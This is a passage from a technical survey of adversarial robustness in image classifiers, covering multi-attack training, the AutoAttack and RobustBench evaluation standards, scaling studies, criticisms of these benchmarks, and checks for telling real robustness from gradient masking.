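| Perceptual, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The perceptual method matched or beat the max strategy in a quarter of the training time. Its best union accuracy came with considerably lower clean accuracy, and both versions resist L∞ and L2 changes less well than networks trained on those norms. Laidlaw and colleagues explain the wider protection by arguing that warping or recolouring an image can produce a huge Lp distance even when people hardly notice the change. An Lp limit large enough to include such changes would make training fail, while LPIPS gives them all similar distances.

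On ImageNet-100, perceptual training kept 32.5% union accuracy over five attacks, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. The max and avg strategies took too much compute to run there, so the comparison leaves out the strongest competing methods. The 2023 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* later tested the method on its eight core attacks. On the same 100 classes, perceptual training did only slightly better than L2 training, with a UA2 of 26.2% against 25.0%. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's higher-level features raised perceptual training's UA2 to 29.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%.

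### MultiRobustBench

By 2023, most papers on the subject used their own selection of attacks and budgets, which made defences hard to compare. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 CIFAR-10 models on nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. These included recolouring, two kinds of warping, two JPEG attacks, and attacks bounded by LPIPS or by one of three Lp norms. None of the models had been trained on all nine types.

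Like UAR, their score compares each model with a network trained on the attack, here a ResNet-18:

competitiveness ratio = 100 × (model's accuracy) / (accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack at that strength).

One ranking of the models uses the average of the 180 ratios, and another uses the lowest. The top score was 67.76 in the first ranking but only 3.30 in the second. The reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, so every model had an accuracy of 3.3% or less under at least one attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

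A noise generator trained with extra data came first in the average ranking. Its clean accuracy of 88.87% matches that of the noise generator in the UA2 comparison, so extra data probably accounts for some of the gain there too. In the worst-case ranking, perceptual training with the penalty on feature variation came first and plain perceptual training second, both with clean accuracies of about 72%.

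Warping was the hardest distortion to resist. Against the elastic attack, the best of the 16 models had an average ratio of 38.48.

Dai and colleagues then trained their own networks to see what affects these scores. Several results differ from what researchers had found for single attacks:

- Smaller networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) generally did better than larger ones, which seemed to fit the training attack too closely.
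- Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score, because robustness to the elastic attack declined.
- A million generated training images raised the average to 69.14 and left the worst case about the same.

The finding on network size may apply only to adversarial training, since the larger ConvNeXt-V2 models that did better on UA2 had none.

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, conclude from the worst-case results that no single model is likely to withstand every present and future attack. They argue that a defence should also include a way to update a deployed model quickly when a new attack appears. In their proposal, the model needs only some robustness to a new attack at first, but must recover within a set time without losing its resistance to older attacks.

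### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds that robustness transfers unevenly. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks and measures how training an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 model on one attack changes its robustness to the others. Training on Lp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change features such as colour or shape, but training on most semantic attacks reduced Lp robustness. The gains and losses added up to −0.355, a net loss, though that total depends on the starting model, which had already specialised in L∞.

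The computation needed to train against several attacks also remains a problem. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) trains on L∞ and L1 attacks by picking one of the two norms for each batch of images, which avoids building both attacks for every image. Laidlaw and colleagues had found that random choice worked badly with four very different attacks, though it may work better with two norms.

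*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and weights each one according to the input. The table compares its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ with that of two earlier methods, ERMC and MSD. MSD comes from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019).

| Dataset | MSD | ERMC | Robust CurveMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.21% | 15.86% | 18.23% |
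| ImageNet-100 | 35.84% | 37.52% | 39.65% |

These are gains of two or three points over the next best method. On CIFAR-100, 28.40% of images were still classified correctly under the L1 attack, and more than a third of those were misclassified under L2 or L∞. Union accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the perturbation budgets match. *S2O*, for example, reports results at L∞ budgets of both 2/255 and 8/255.

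*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) tested leading CIFAR-10 models with several norms and reported a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it comes from one researcher's evaluation of a new toolkit, but its direction agrees with MultiRobustBench.

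## Standard attack sets and leaderboards for adversarially trained models

Testers have to run the same attacks on all adversarially trained models to rank them. Mądry and colleagues scored the first ones with PGD, using both cross-entropy and the Carlini and Wagner margin loss. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% under 30 steps with the margin loss. At a budget of 0.3, their digit network kept 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps with cross-entropy and 94.0% under the same number with the margin loss. Running the cross-entropy attack for 100 steps from 20 random starting points lowered the digit network's accuracy to 89.3%, so two careful testers could have reported scores about four points apart for the same network.

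In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning, and recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence. Two of the four are versions of PGD that correct what Croce and Hein saw as its main faults, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

### A step size that adjusts itself

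With a fixed step size, PGD's loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so a longer run adds little. Auto-PGD starts with large steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress slows:

1. Start with a step of 2ε, which is enough to cross the whole allowed range.
2. Take gradient steps with momentum, so that each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.
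3. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since then and the step size did not change at the last checkpoint.
4. After each halving, go back to the best point found so far.

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, the initial step size is 16/255. The search can keep that size if 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss, but halves it if only 16 do. If the search halves the step size at each of the first four checkpoints, it is 1/255 after iteration 70. The tester only has to choose the number of iterations.

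### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A network's answer doesn't change if someone multiplies all its logits by 100, but cross-entropy does. Croce and Hein therefore designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(logit of the correct class − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

The loss is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because the numerator and denominator scale equally. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change it either.

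Suppose a three-class network, given a photograph of a cat, outputs logits of 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 2 for "fire engine". The DLR loss is −(7 − 4)/(7 − 2) = −0.6. The table compares this with the other two losses before and after scaling.

| | Logits 7, 4, 2 | Logits 700, 400, 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat" | 94.7% | 100% after rounding |
| Cross-entropy | 0.055 | 0 |
| Largest other logit minus that of "cat" | −3 | −300 |
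| DLR | −0.6 | −0.6 |

After scaling, the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes, as it did in defensively distilled networks. The margin loss still has a usable gradient, though Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough scale could in principle mask it too.

Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered the accuracy of a published CIFAR-10 network only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered it to 41.16%. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD with cross-entropy much more effective.

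AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which replaces the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth largest. Without this change, if the target in the example were "fire engine", the fraction would be (7 − 2)/(7 − 2). It would stay at 1 as long as the order of the classes stayed the same, so the gradient of the loss would be zero. With the change, and a fourth class at 0, the loss is −(7 − 2)/(7 − 1) = −0.83.

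Croce and Hein tested the new step rule and the new loss separately on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ changes. The table gives average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version of PGD that did best most often.

| Loss | PGD with momentum and a fixed step | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered accuracy by four to five points, and adjusting the step size lowered it by one or two. The DLR loss was only slightly better than the margin loss on average but more dependable, since on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse and never more than five points better.

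### Four attacks in sequence

AutoAttack runs its attacks in a fixed order, and each one works only on the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 iterations.
2. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 iterations on each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, on the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

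FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and the target class as flat near the current image, as DeepFool does, and looks for the nearest point across it. It succeeds if the change it finds is within the budget. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. It doesn't use gradients, so it can find adversarial examples for a model whose gradients are useless.

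AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for 48 of the 49 non-random models that Croce and Hein tested. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of PGD with 200 iterations each. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 runs. Accuracy was below the published figure for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

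The table shows what each attack contributed on five CIFAR-10 models, at budgets of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Published accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
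| Adversarial interpolation training | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

For bilateral and interpolation training, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy would have seemed to confirm the published figures. FAB was the best single attack on bilateral training, but it found no adversarial examples for k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack did best. Square Attack was also the strongest on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied for strongest on the ninth. Across all 49 models, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack, while each of the other three attacks was at least 59 points behind on some model.

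On ordinary adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square Attack add little to the two Auto-PGD attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that they found nothing on its CIFAR-10 networks that the Auto-PGD attacks had missed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves FAB out for this reason. Dropping attacks saves computation but gives a tester fewer ways to discover that a model's gradients are misleading.

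### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned AutoAttack into a public ranking of models. It has leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 also has an L2 leaderboard with a budget of 0.5. A model can enter only if

- its gradients with respect to the image are generally not zero;
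- it gives the same output every time it sees the same image;
- it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying.

These rules exclude most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke by working around their gradients. Testers have to adapt their attack to each such defence, which makes the results hard to compare. Croce and colleagues preferred a reliable ranking to one that accepts every defence. They acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules if reliable standard tests appear. Entrants also have to describe their method in a public paper and share the trained model, so the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves.

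The rule against randomness excludes networks such as the one in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), which is built from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the randomised version of AutoAttack. This is higher than any result on the leaderboard, but they say the figures aren't directly comparable. They list DiffPure at 71.29% in the same test, although attacks with better gradients later reduced its accuracy to about 46%. They also used transfer attacks and Square Attack, but their result can't count as a record until someone tests the network with an attack designed for it.

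The organisers also invite outsiders to attack the listed models, because a fixed test may miss weaknesses and designers may adapt their defences to it. If another attack reduces a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the model's "best known" accuracy and ranks the model by it.

AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-Winners-Take-All, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points. Restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced that model's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

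### The record on CIFAR-10

These were the top seven models on RobustBench's L∞ leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in April 2026.

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large network from a 2024 scaling study | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | Smaller network from the scaling study | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
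| 4 | Robust Principles | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | Better Diffusion Models | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 6 | MixedNUTS, a combination of two networks | 95.19% | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| 7 | Robust Principles with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the same model first. On CIFAR-100, the top-ranked model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

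MeanSparse shows why outside attacks matter. It suppresses small variations in the internal features of an already trained network. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, it seemed to raise the accuracy of the first-ranked network by 1.6 points and that of Robust Principles by one point. Under an adaptive attack that combined Auto-PGD with BPDA, the modified networks were 0.6 and 2.1 points less accurate than the originals. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive attack reduced the modified network's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, slightly below the original's 42.66%. MeanSparse had apparently made the gradients less useful without making the networks more robust. AutoAttack's warning did not catch this, since RobustBench marks neither CIFAR-10 entry as potentially unreliable.

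The next table uses the best-known accuracies on RobustBench to trace the rise since the first adversarially trained models.

| Date | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES, a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | A larger network with extra images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
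| March 2021 | Better data augmentation | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 percentage points between 2018 and October 2020, and by about eight more by 2024. Much of the rise came from extra training images. The best entry that lists no extra or generated images has a robust accuracy of 58.09%.

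Every method in this table is a form of adversarial training. For comparison, the ordinary network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero.

### How far more computation can take it

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, produced the leading model as part of a study of why progress had slowed. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

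L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E.

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Better generated images reduce both B and E.

According to this formula, extra computation is best used to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate, provided that the images are good. The previous record holder's network was too large for its data. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million and raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their record model took more computation, over 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

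The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the top AI chips of 2024. That is up to a billion times as much computation as the record model used, so the estimate extends the fitted curve far beyond the data. Better training methods or network designs could change the curve.

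To find out whether the limit came from the networks or from the test, three of the researchers labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that their best model got wrong under AutoAttack. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's limit.

The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. They counted an image as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had led both the model and most of the people to choose the same wrong class. In the others, no object was clearly visible. Without the invalid images, the model's accuracy would be 79.49% and the people's 96.46%.

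The human estimate is rough because it comes from only three colleagues, who saw images designed to fool the network rather than people. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all their errors. But the study gives good reason to think that 100% is the wrong target at 8/255, because some of the changes that the rules allow alter what a picture shows.

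### Objections to the benchmark

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even a simple detector can spot the changes it makes to images. They attacked networks that had not been adversarially trained. Their detector used a Fourier transform to split each image into wave patterns and passed the strengths of those patterns to a standard classifier. A second version did the same with the outputs of the network's inner layers. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Its last two columns show the share of all images that fooled the network and escaped detection.

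| Attack | Fooled the network | Also escaped the image detector | Also escaped the inner-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.27% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0.00% | 0.33% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 47.00% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 42.67% | 40.67% |

Lorenz and colleagues also doubt that results on small images carry over to larger ones. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, 11.00% of AutoAttack's images fooled the network and evaded the image detector, compared with 4.33% at 64 by 64 pixels. The rate for the Carlini and Wagner attack barely changed, at about 48% and 46%.

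These results don't show that a detector would protect a model. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector, and Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they tested once they designed their attacks to do so. The comparison also favours minimum-norm attacks, which stop as soon as they cross the boundary, while AutoAttack may use its whole budget. Lorenz and colleagues tried smaller budgets and still found AutoAttack easy to detect. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues later found give some support to their concern about the size of the budget, although those images came from attacks on a much more robust model.

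Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small Lp changes is necessary but not sufficient, and that a high score does not make a model safe to deploy. They chose established budgets meant to preserve the correct label. Their separate leaderboards for random image corruptions such as fog and blur cover some larger changes, and they named sparse changes, several norms at once and unforeseen attacks as possible additions. RobustBench's website also lists other uses for Lp robustness, such as transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret.

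Another objection is that designers can tune a defence to AutoAttack, deliberately or not. The admission rules do not fully prevent this, since dummy-class defences satisfy all three rules and still cause AutoAttack to overestimate their robustness. The organisers rely on outside attacks to correct such cases. That worked for MeanSparse, but it depends on someone attacking each new entry.

*VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for leaving out ordinary models, which makes it hard to see how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard does include one ordinary network, which scores only 1.1 points higher than the top-ranked model on clean images. But that network is much smaller, and Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%. *VanillaBench* finds that the gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed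 but remains substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

### Measuring the whole curve

A ranking at a budget of 8/255 does not show how models compare at smaller or larger budgets. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, propose replacing the single budget with a curve that shows robust accuracy at every budget. They build it from the distances that minimum-norm attacks find for each image.

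For example, suppose that two models face three test images, and the attacks find these smallest L∞ changes, in units of 1/255:

| | Model A | Model B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Image 2 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Image 3 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Average | 7 | 8.33 | 9 |

At a budget of 8, model A ranks higher because it withstands the attack on two of the three images and model B on only one. Model B ranks higher at a budget of 5, where it withstands the attack on all three images and model A on two, and at a budget of 11, where it withstands the attack on one image and model A on none.

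Scionis and colleagues summarise each curve with the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which is the area under the model's curve divided by the area for an imaginary model that matches the best real model on every image. The area under such a curve is the average smallest change, so model A scores 7/9 = 0.78 and model B scores 8.33/9 = 0.93.

The curve's accuracy depends on the attacks used to compute it, so the researchers combined several from a pool of seven, including DDN, FMN and a new minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. They measured computation in queries, counting each forward or backward pass through the model. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly added whichever attack, restart or extra running time brought the largest improvement per query, until they reached a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. For L∞, the smallest set consists of one run of FMN and several of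 the new Auto-PGD. The researchers chose the sets using 17 robust models and then tested them on 13 others.

They scored each set of attacks using the *AttackBench* method, in which 100% means that the set matches the best result of the whole pool on every image. The table gives the average scores for the 13 test models at 12,000 queries.

| Norm | AutoAttack | New attack set | Models on which the new set did at least as well |
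|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 |
| L2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 |
| L∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 |

The improvement is clear for L2 but very small for L∞, the norm of the main leaderboard. The comparison may also slightly favour the new sets. AutoAttack gives a result for only one budget at a time, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. They also chose their own attacks from the same pool that defined a perfect score. For L0, which AutoAttack does not cover, the new sets provide the first standard test.

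When the budget changed, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the rankings under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under L∞. However, the researchers found only one pair of models that swapped places at an L∞ budget above the standard one, so most of the L∞ changes probably occur at smaller budgets.

DOI doesn't require choosing a budget, but it gives robustness to large changes the same weight as robustness to small ones. The area extends to the budget at which even the imaginary model fails on every image, and some changes near that budget may be large enough to make the original label wrong. A model could therefore score highly partly because it keeps its original answer on images that a person would now label differently.

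## How to tell a robust model from a failed attack

High accuracy under attack can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack failed. To find out which, testers run more attacks and compare the results with the pattern that working attacks would produce. Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for this in 2019, choosing items that would each have exposed a flaw in several earlier tests.

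### What a working attack must do

With no limit on the change, an attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so accuracy must fall to zero. In L∞, a change of half the pixel range is enough to reduce any model to guessing. On MNIST, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so any reported median L2 robustness above 9 must be wrong.

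Mahmood and colleagues ran the unlimited-budget check on their ballot-paper networks, using attacks with cross-entropy loss. At a budget of 255/255, PGD with momentum left one network at 16% accuracy. On another network, the one-step fast gradient sign method reduced accuracy to zero, but the iterative attacks did not. That result also fails a second check, because an iterative attack can take the same step and then continue, so it should never do worse.

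A larger perturbation budget should also never make an attack less successful, because it still allows every smaller change. A plot of accuracy against budget is enough to make all of these checks.

Adding steps to an attack should eventually stop raising its success rate. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this by doubling the number of steps. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though researchers have found cases that needed a million. A tester has little excuse for stopping early, because few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

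Testers can also plot the loss at each step. If it keeps jumping back and forth, the step size is probably too large. If it rises and levels off, the search has stopped making progress. This is a reason to trust that the attack has run long enough, but it can't be used to rank models by robustness. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares the loss curves of three models over 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1. One model had ordinary training and the other two had adversarial training, at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. All three curves levelled off, and those of the two adversarially trained models looked much alike, although the models' accuracies at ε = 0.2 were very different.

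An attacker who has the gradients can also do anything that an attacker without them can. If gradient-free attacks or examples transferred from another network do better than a white-box attack, the white-box attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist. *SOAR* (2020) reports an extreme case, in which a network trained with one version of its proposed method kept 89.24% accuracy under white-box PGD but 2.86% under transferred examples. The paper attributes this to gradient masking and uses a different starting point for the final method. It also counts the nonzero entries of the gradient, which is a useful direct check because L∞ PGD follows only the sign of each entry and so gets no direction from an entry that is zero.

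Carlini and colleagues advise comparing white-box and gradient-free attacks image by image, because a white-box attack may do better on average and still fail on images that a gradient-free attack breaks. They also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images, since random changes should not break any image on which the optimised attack failed.

Gradient-free attacks have trouble with defences that behave randomly, so their failure is weaker evidence of robustness. The tester can fix the random choices and attack that one version. If the attack still fails, it is probably not working properly. Once it succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness, and the success rate should fall. The tester can also remove the parts of a defence meant to provide protection. If the remaining model still looks robust, something else is interfering with the attack.

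Checking a model's design for suspicious components isn't enough to rule out a failed attack. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small network in front of an existing classifier and trained the combination for one epoch or less at a low learning rate. Every part of the combined model had a usable derivative. The model kept the classifier's accuracy and was unusually resistant to Auto-PGD and FAB, but the researchers found evidence that this resistance came from gradient masking.

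### A defence that passes

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) tests its own defence with five checks from Athalye and colleagues. The perturbation budget is 8/255 unless the table lists another.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Many steps beat one step | Accuracy of 76.81% after one step of PGD, 44.83% after 40 |
| White-box attacks beat transferred ones | 44.83% under white-box PGD, 70.13% under transferred PGD |
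| An unlimited budget always succeeds | 0% |
| Random search finds nothing new | No adversarial examples among 100,000 random points around images that survived PGD |
| Larger budgets succeed more often | 44.83% at 8/255, 26.59% at 16/255, 14.66% at 32/255, 8.12% at 64/255 |

The paper concludes that the defence does not rely on gradient masking. These results support that conclusion, but they don't show that the true robust accuracy is 44.83%. AutoAttack reduced the measured accuracy to 39.43%, so an attack can pass every check and still miss adversarial examples for about 5% of inputs.

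Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically. They expect some useless defences to satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences of the time, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all.

A tester can sometimes find a reason to doubt a defence before running any attacks. *DIGN* (2026) describes a defence that uses noise and a smoothing filter. On CIFAR-10, one version has an accuracy of 82.09% on clean images and 75.68% under AutoAttack, a gap of about six points, compared with 20 points for the top model on RobustBench. The new defence may be that good, but earlier defences with noise and filters often looked good until someone averaged the gradients properly, so a retest should start with that step.

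### DINOv2 under three attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* compares DINOv2, the large vision model that came first on UA2 without adversarial training, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under three L∞ attacks of increasing strength. The first is PGD, run for 50 steps on ImageNet. The second is Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, and the third adds targeted Auto-PGD to the second.

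| Attack | Budget | ResNet-50, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | DINOv2, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 46.8% | 16.7% | 64.5% | 42.3% |
| PGD | 4/255 | 38.9% | 15.3% | 45.7% | 39.7% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 23.9% | 14.4% | 15.7% | 37.7% |
| Auto-PGD | 2/255 | 46.2% | 1.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 37.9% | 0.8% | 45.2% | 17.3% |
| Auto-PGD | 8/255 | 22.6% | 0.7% | 14.7% | 14.5% |
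| With targeted Auto-PGD | 2/255 | 43.6% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| With targeted Auto-PGD | 4/255 | 33.8% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| With targeted Auto-PGD | 8/255 | 18.4% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% |

With a perturbation limit of 4/255 on ImageNet, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under PGD and 0.8% under Auto-PGD, and adding the targeted attack reduced it to zero. Across the same attacks, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. PGD alone had therefore given a fairly accurate estimate of the ResNet-50's robustness but had greatly overestimated DINOv2's.

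The PGD results alone gave reason to suspect that the attack on DINOv2 was failing. When the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255, the ResNet-50 lost 22.9 points and DINOv2 lost 2.3. If the budget had been limiting the attack on DINOv2, quadrupling it should have made a large difference, so something else was stopping the search on the images that survived.

On ImageNet-100, the mistake would have reversed the ranking of two models. Under PGD at 8/255, DINOv2 has 37.7% accuracy and the ResNet-50 has 15.7%, so DINOv2, which has no robustness, appears more than twice as robust as the ResNet-50, which was trained to be robust.

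The paper doesn't explain why PGD failed. Cross-entropy can't be the only reason, because Auto-PGD with the same loss removed nearly all of DINOv2's remaining accuracy on ImageNet. How the search sets its step size probably mattered most there. On ImageNet-100, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy still left 17.3% accuracy at 4/255, so changing the loss and using specific targets seem to have mattered more.

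A weak attack can make other large pretrained models look robust in the same way. In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, kept an average accuracy of 17.38% over several datasets under ten steps of PGD at a budget of only 1/255. AutoAttack reduced this to 1.74%.

### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks compare attacks on a model whose true robustness nobody knows. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead change the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, and then see whether the attack finds it. Their binarisation test works on one image at a time:

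1. Keep the defended network but remove its final layer.
2. Pick many random points close to the image, and at least one at the edge of the allowed budget.
3. Train a new final layer to put the close points in one class and the edge point in another.
4. Run the attack on the new two-class model, starting from the original image.

The original image belongs to the first class and the planted point to the second, so a working attack should succeed on nearly every image. The task must also be hard enough that random guessing rarely succeeds, or a useless attack could pass.

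This test exposes masking in the two-pixel model that rounds each value to the nearest tenth. With a budget of 0.35, changes below 0.05 round to (0, 0), and a planted change of (0.35, 0.35) rounds to (0.4, 0.4). The new final layer can separate them by predicting the second class when the two rounded changes add up to more than 0.4. PGD starts at the original image, finds a gradient of zero and never moves, so it fails the test. BPDA, which ignores the rounding when it computes gradients, moves both pixels by 0.1 a step and succeeds on the third step. PGD's failure on the original model was therefore not evidence of robustness.

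Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences. The original attacks on eleven of them failed the test, and the stronger attacks that later broke those defences passed it. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" also failed a test of this kind.

Failing the test is strong evidence against an attack, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because the new final layer may be easier to fool than the old one.

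### Scoring attacks against each other

*AttackBench* ranks attacks to find out which ones testers should use. Cinà and colleagues draw a "best" curve of accuracy against budget from the smallest changes that any attack found, and the local optimality score measures how close a single attack's curve comes to it:

score = (ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best curve).

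Here ρ is the model's accuracy on clean images and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Both areas are measured over budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the best curve scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial examples within ε₀ scores 0.

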